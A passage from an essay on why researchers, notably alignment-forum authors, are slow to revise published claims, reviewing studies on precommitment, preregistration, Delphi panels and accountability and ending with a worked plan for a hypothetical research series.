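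An author who posts an early idea on a forum commits to it publicly but may get no criticism, because attention on forums is uneven. In March 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel's *An alignment journal coming soon* announced a journal with paid reviewers. It argued that forums are faster than journals but don't certify quality, and that trends and hype can distort which work gets reviewed. People founding a journal have a reason to stress these problems, but others describe similar ones. *Critically engaging with long articles* claims that readers often ignore long, reasonable criticism because it takes effort to answer. In 2023, *No you need to write clearer* described LessWrong as better suited to fuller write-ups than to rapid feedback, and suggested chat servers, short posts and trusted friends for new ideas.

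### How often authors change a claim

The second term is even harder to estimate. The study of 1,482 preprint comments did not check whether authors changed anything in later versions, and no comparable count seems to exist for forum posts. *Examples of someone admitting an error or changing a key* includes a writer who decided that the approach of an earlier post on charitable giving was wrong, and Ajeya Cotra, who raised the probability of 15% by 2036 in her report on AI timelines to about 35%. These examples can't give a rate, because nobody collects the cases where an author read a sound objection and left the post as it was. They also don't show that comments caused the changes.

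In the illustration, publishing is the worse choice only if willingness to revise falls by more than half in public. The experiment by John and colleagues offers weak evidence about the size of that drop. Participants were about a tenth less likely to back down in front of 20 evaluators than in front of one, and the difference could have been chance. If authors behaved the same way, a private willingness of 0.8 would fall to about 0.72 in public, and publishing would correct 43% of flaws. However, the participants had no series of posts to defend, and none of them could revise in private.

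On this evidence, the first term probably determines the better choice more often than the second does. With a public willingness of 0.72, publishing is better than the private route as long as critics have at least a one in three chance of finding the flaw. A well-known author on an active forum may well have that chance, but an unknown author whose post gets two short comments probably doesn't, and would do better to find one competent reader, in public or in private.

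### Persisting with a plan and persisting in a belief

A researcher who dropped every project at the first good objection would finish nothing, and fields have benefited from people who carried on when others gave up. Some people would therefore object that the model makes stubbornness look purely harmful. But these are reasons to persist with a plan, which an author can do while fully revising the belief behind it.

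Suppose the author whose confidence should fall to 37% has a year of funding left. A rival approach would have a 45% chance of success with a full year's work, but the author would need six months to learn it, which cuts the chance to 25%. Staying is the better choice, and the author can say so while reporting 37%. If a rival with a 50% chance needed no retraining, the author should switch. An author whose confidence had stopped falling at 60% would stay in both cases, which is right in the first but wrong in the second.

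A claim is no more likely to be true because it is one's own, so an author should give their own old post about as much weight as the same post by an equally informed colleague. Authors have more reason to stick with their own plans, because skills, data and half-finished proofs are worth more to the person who has them, and constantly reopening a decision takes time from carrying it out.

A field has a further reason to want some researchers to persist with an approach that looks less likely to work. Suppose one approach has a 50% chance of working and another has an independent 37% chance. If everybody works on the first, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%. If half the researchers work on each, and half is enough to give each a full trial, the chance rises to about 69% (1 − 0.50 × 0.63). Graham makes a similar argument in *Crazy New Ideas* for implausible ideas from people who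 know their subject. He argues that these ideas only have to be good bets, and he thinks that anyone who backed all of them would come out ahead.

None of this requires the people on the second approach to think it has a 60% chance. If they claim it does, a funder who compares their figure with the first approach's honest 50% will rank the two in the wrong order. People can work hard on something they expect to fail. Turner, for example, promoted shard theory while giving it about a 5% chance of being a fairly direct route to solving alignment. Researchers can also persist with a question while having very little loyalty to any particular answer. tsvibt, who worked on the hardest part of alignment for about a decade, advises them to stay with its fundamental questions for as long as it takes, and to break five proposed answers before trying to build more.

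Recruitment is the harder problem. An author who honestly gives an idea a 37% chance of success may lose collaborators and money to a rival who claims 60% for an idea that is no better, and the field could then abandon the first author's approach too soon. Splitting researchers between approaches therefore depends on funders and readers being willing to support an idea that its own author calls a long shot.

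## Measures that make revision easier

Authors have to notice that their idea has become a long shot before they can say so. Psychologists and forecasters have tested several procedures that might help, though almost never on people defending a research agenda. The procedures address different causes of revising too little, so an author who worries about looking unreliable needs different help from one who has collected only supporting reasons.

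### Deciding in advance what would count against the claim

An author who judges the strength of evidence before it exists doesn't yet know which answer would be convenient. Suppose our researcher plans an experiment and writes down that a negative result is 40% likely if the claim is false and 10% likely if it is true. If the result is negative, the researcher is already committed to lowering their confidence in the claim from 70% to about 37%. Stopping at 60% would contradict the written figures, so the pressure to be consistent would now favour revision.

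*Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) tested a version of this idea. In the earlier studies, people attempted a difficult set of anagrams and predicted how well they would do. Some did so before they started and others only after they had finished.

| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | People who predicted beforehand were further from their actual scores, and changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more |
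| 2 | The effect was strongest among people who tested their predictions directly |
| 3 | How much people changed their opinion was related to how valid they considered the task |
| 4 | Faulty or shifting memory of their first ability ratings did not seem to explain the effect |
| 5 | The larger gap between prediction and outcome did seem to explain it |
| 6 | Committing to an evaluation of new scientific studies beforehand removed the link between people's initial beliefs and their evaluations, and increased updating |

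People who gave their predictions afterwards had presumably shifted them towards what had just happened, so little of it surprised them. Study 6 is closest to the author's situation. It prevents people from dismissing a result they dislike by deciding that the test was poor, a possibility that Study 3 suggests.

What participants recorded may explain why these results seem to conflict with the pea-counting experiment, in which students who wrote down an estimate made less use of later information. The Bonn students recorded the same number they would later have to change. Ebersole's participants recorded a prediction about a test, then changed a separate belief about their ability. People have reason to defend a belief they recorded, but a failed prediction gives them a reason to revise the belief behind it. Participants in both of Ebersole's groups had also apparently rated their ability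 at the start, so comparing the groups doesn't show whether recording that belief made it harder to change. Ebersole's participants also received more conclusive feedback, since an anagram score settles a prediction about that score, while strangers' average guess doesn't settle how many peas are in a bowl. Nobody appears to have varied these things in a single experiment, so this explanation is an inference.

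*The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* reports a similar pattern in samples of 704 and 1,073 people. Participants rated their beliefs, then either predicted the relevant evidence and received feedback or just saw the evidence. The further off their predictions were, the more they changed their beliefs, and people who made large errors changed more than those who made no prediction. But nobody can randomly assign people to make large errors, and those who make them may have more to learn from the evidence. In all these studies, people who revised more did not necessarily revise more accurately.

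Commitments made in advance can also be too weak. McDiarmid asked a random subset of the psychologists how they would respond to six possible replication results. When the real results should have lowered the psychologists' confidence in an effect, it fell from 63% to 28% on average. They had predicted a slightly smaller fall, to about 31%. Both were far too small by the Bayesian standard, which was a fall to 5%. McDiarmid does not report whether making the predictions affected how much people changed their confidence. An author's own rule may be just as lenient, so a colleague should estimate the same two probabilities separately before anyone sees the result.

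### Committing to a question or a method

An author can also publicly commit to investigating a question. Someone who has promised to find out whether a method works keeps that promise even if the result is negative, so they have less reason to bolster the case for the method.

*The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, 2017) describes preregistration as fixing the research questions and analysis plan before observing the outcomes, so that researchers don't mistake an explanation they thought of afterwards for a prediction they tested. Physicists use blind analysis, settling how to analyse their data before they can see the real result. MacCoun (2017) discusses how psychologists could adapt this method.

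Preregistration is supposed to protect researchers from hindsight bias, the feeling of having expected a result all along. Hartmut Blank and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 351 conference poster presenters. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that they found a correlation of −.01 between preregistering a study and finding its results expected. With that many people, the 95% interval runs from about −.11 to .09, so any link is weak. But the presenters presumably chose whether to preregister, and a researcher can find a result unsurprising and still revise a belief correctly.

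Other experiments compare process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a judgment, with outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turns out. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgments in fairly simple tasks, where each clue contributes separately to the answer. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen) found no benefit in either kind of task when people had to justify their process on randomly selected trials. Research agendas look more like the complex tasks, because the importance of a failed experiment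 usually depends on the rest of the evidence.

Process accountability may also work less well when luck matters. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) points out that earlier experiments mostly used stable tasks, in which good practice fairly reliably produces good results. In its ten-month forecasting tournament, participants held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning. This result may not apply to authors of research agendas, because they seldom learn whether they were right, as forecasters regularly do.

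*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, criticises this literature for neglecting what a demand for justification signals to its recipient. If readers insist on seeing the method, an author may conclude that they don't trust the work. Authors would probably do better to volunteer the method by opening a series with the question and the planned test and leaving the conclusion for a later post.

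### Revising anonymously before names are attached

Researchers at the RAND Corporation designed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would. As Rowe and Wright (2001) describe it in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A facilitator summarises the answers without names, often as a simple average, and the experts answer again. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the average of the final answers as the group's judgment. People can change their answers without losing face because the others don't know who gave which. This reduces concern for reputation, but experts may still feel privately committed to an answer because they wrote it down.

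In the studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five, less accurate in one, and tied in two. In another, the better method depended on the task. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as five to one about 22% of the time. There is stronger evidence that Delphi improves on a plain average of people's independent or first-round answers. It was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, although in seven of the 12 the advantage was partial or not statistically significant.

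Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on estimation task*, found less difference. Their 227 participants estimated percentages for ten factual questions, with 11 groups using each of the four methods. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi did better than face-to-face meetings on two questions and about as well on the other eight. The task didn't involve knowledge that only some members had, so the groups had little to gain from pooling what they knew.

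None of these comparisons isolates anonymity, because a Delphi group differs from a meeting in several ways. The kind of feedback also matters. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright showed some panellists the others' average forecasts and different panellists only the others' reasons. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to become more accurate. Those who saw averages made larger changes that tended not to improve accuracy. Seeing an anonymous average may therefore push people towards the majority much as a meeting does.

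Before publishing, an author could ask several people from different specialities to estimate the probability that the central claim is right and write a paragraph of reasons. The author would do the same anonymously. Everyone would then read the reasons without names and answer again. In a small field, a facilitator might have to reword the reasons to hide who wrote them.

### Showing a draft to a few critics

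Authors who receive criticism privately before publishing don't yet have a public claim to defend. Nobody appears to have tested whether they accept more of it as a result. Asking more critics may also help. If each has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw and they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 66% with three critics (1 − 0.7³) and 83% with five.

Critics who share the author's assumptions will tend to miss the same flaws. If all three would notice exactly the same things, the chance of catching a flaw stays at 30% even if they all read the draft. Rowe and Wright recommend experts with different backgrounds for Delphi panels, and the advice probably applies here, so at least one critic should work outside the author's usual forum. The author should also ask for reasons instead of a verdict, given how panellists responded to reasons and to verdicts. The author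 should ask before writing the conclusion, because even a private draft can commit its writer.

### Letting somebody else decide whether to continue

People have less need to justify a position if someone else made the original case for it. This may be why the students in Staw's study gave less money to a failing choice when someone else had made it. Later studies have not always found this effect.

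Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in 1992. According to secondary accounts, people invested less in a losing course of action if they had set minimum targets beforehand, if they were accountable for how they made the decision, or if a bad outcome was less threatening to them. This supports the first two measures in a situation fairly similar to an author deciding whether to spend another year on an agenda, although the decisions studied were about money rather than beliefs.

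A new decision-maker usually knows less than the author and may depend on the author's account of the evidence. The author should therefore hand over the test, the results and the strongest objections, and recommend a decision only after the decision-maker has formed a view. If the author works alone, nobody can enforce the decision, but a colleague could agree to publish it.

### Where changing one's mind earns credit

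On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded, even partly, awards a "delta" to the person who changed their view and explains what changed. Posters say at the start that they are open to persuasion, so conceding a point is consistent with what they said.

Chenhao Tan and colleagues studied these discussions in *Winning Arguments* (2016). Challengers who replied early were more likely to succeed. Some back-and-forth helped, but long exchanges rarely ended in a delta. Successful replies tended to use different words from the original post, and posters who wrote "I" were easier to persuade than those who wrote "we". The last result is only a correlation, but it may interest authors who write for a research group.

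The study can't show that the forum's rules make people revise more, because people who post there have chosen to invite disagreement. A delta also shows only that an argument was persuasive, not that it was correct. Authors could still borrow the custom by ending each post with the names of commenters who changed the argument and what each changed.

### A plan for one series

Suppose the author could restart the invented "quiet drift" series. In the original first post, the author claimed with 85% confidence that quiet drift is one real phenomenon. In the new first post, the author asks whether three ways of measuring drift rank the same 20 AI models in roughly the same order, as they should if there is only one phenomenon. The author also specifies how low the agreement must be to count as failure, and leaves open whether drift is dangerous and whether it deserves a research programme.

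The author also publishes two probabilities of failure, 10% if the claim is right and 60% if it is wrong. Failure would therefore divide the odds by six, from 5.67 to 0.94, and lower the author's confidence to 49%. Success would raise it to 93%. If the author had instead put the two probabilities at 30% and 48%, failure would leave confidence at 78%. The colleague's separate estimate is meant to catch this kind of leniency.

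If the measures disagree, the author publishes the result, adds a correction to the definition and stops the series. The series can resume only if an uninvolved colleague decides that a revised definition deserves a new test.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how likely each result is before the test | The author and a colleague, separately | Ebersole's studies support judging evidence beforehand; the colleague's estimate is untested |
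| Criticise the question and method | Three readers, one from another field | Untested |
| Give anonymous probabilities, read the reasons and answer again | Five to ten readers and the author | Tested for group accuracy, with mixed results; untested for an author's willingness to revise |
| Publish the question, the method and the result that would stop the series | The author | Experiments on process accountability are mixed; minimum targets have some support |
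| Decide whether to continue | A colleague outside the series | Some support from spending decisions |
| Credit the commenters who changed the argument | The author | Untested |

Nobody has tested the steps together. A published stopping rule is also a commitment, and it could be unwise. For example, the test might fail because of a programming error, which would give the author good reason to set the result aside. Before anyone sees the results, the colleague should therefore check the method and decide which faults would invalidate the test. An author who has time for only one step should probably write down the two probabilities and send them to somebody, because this takes a few minutes and has the most direct experimental support.
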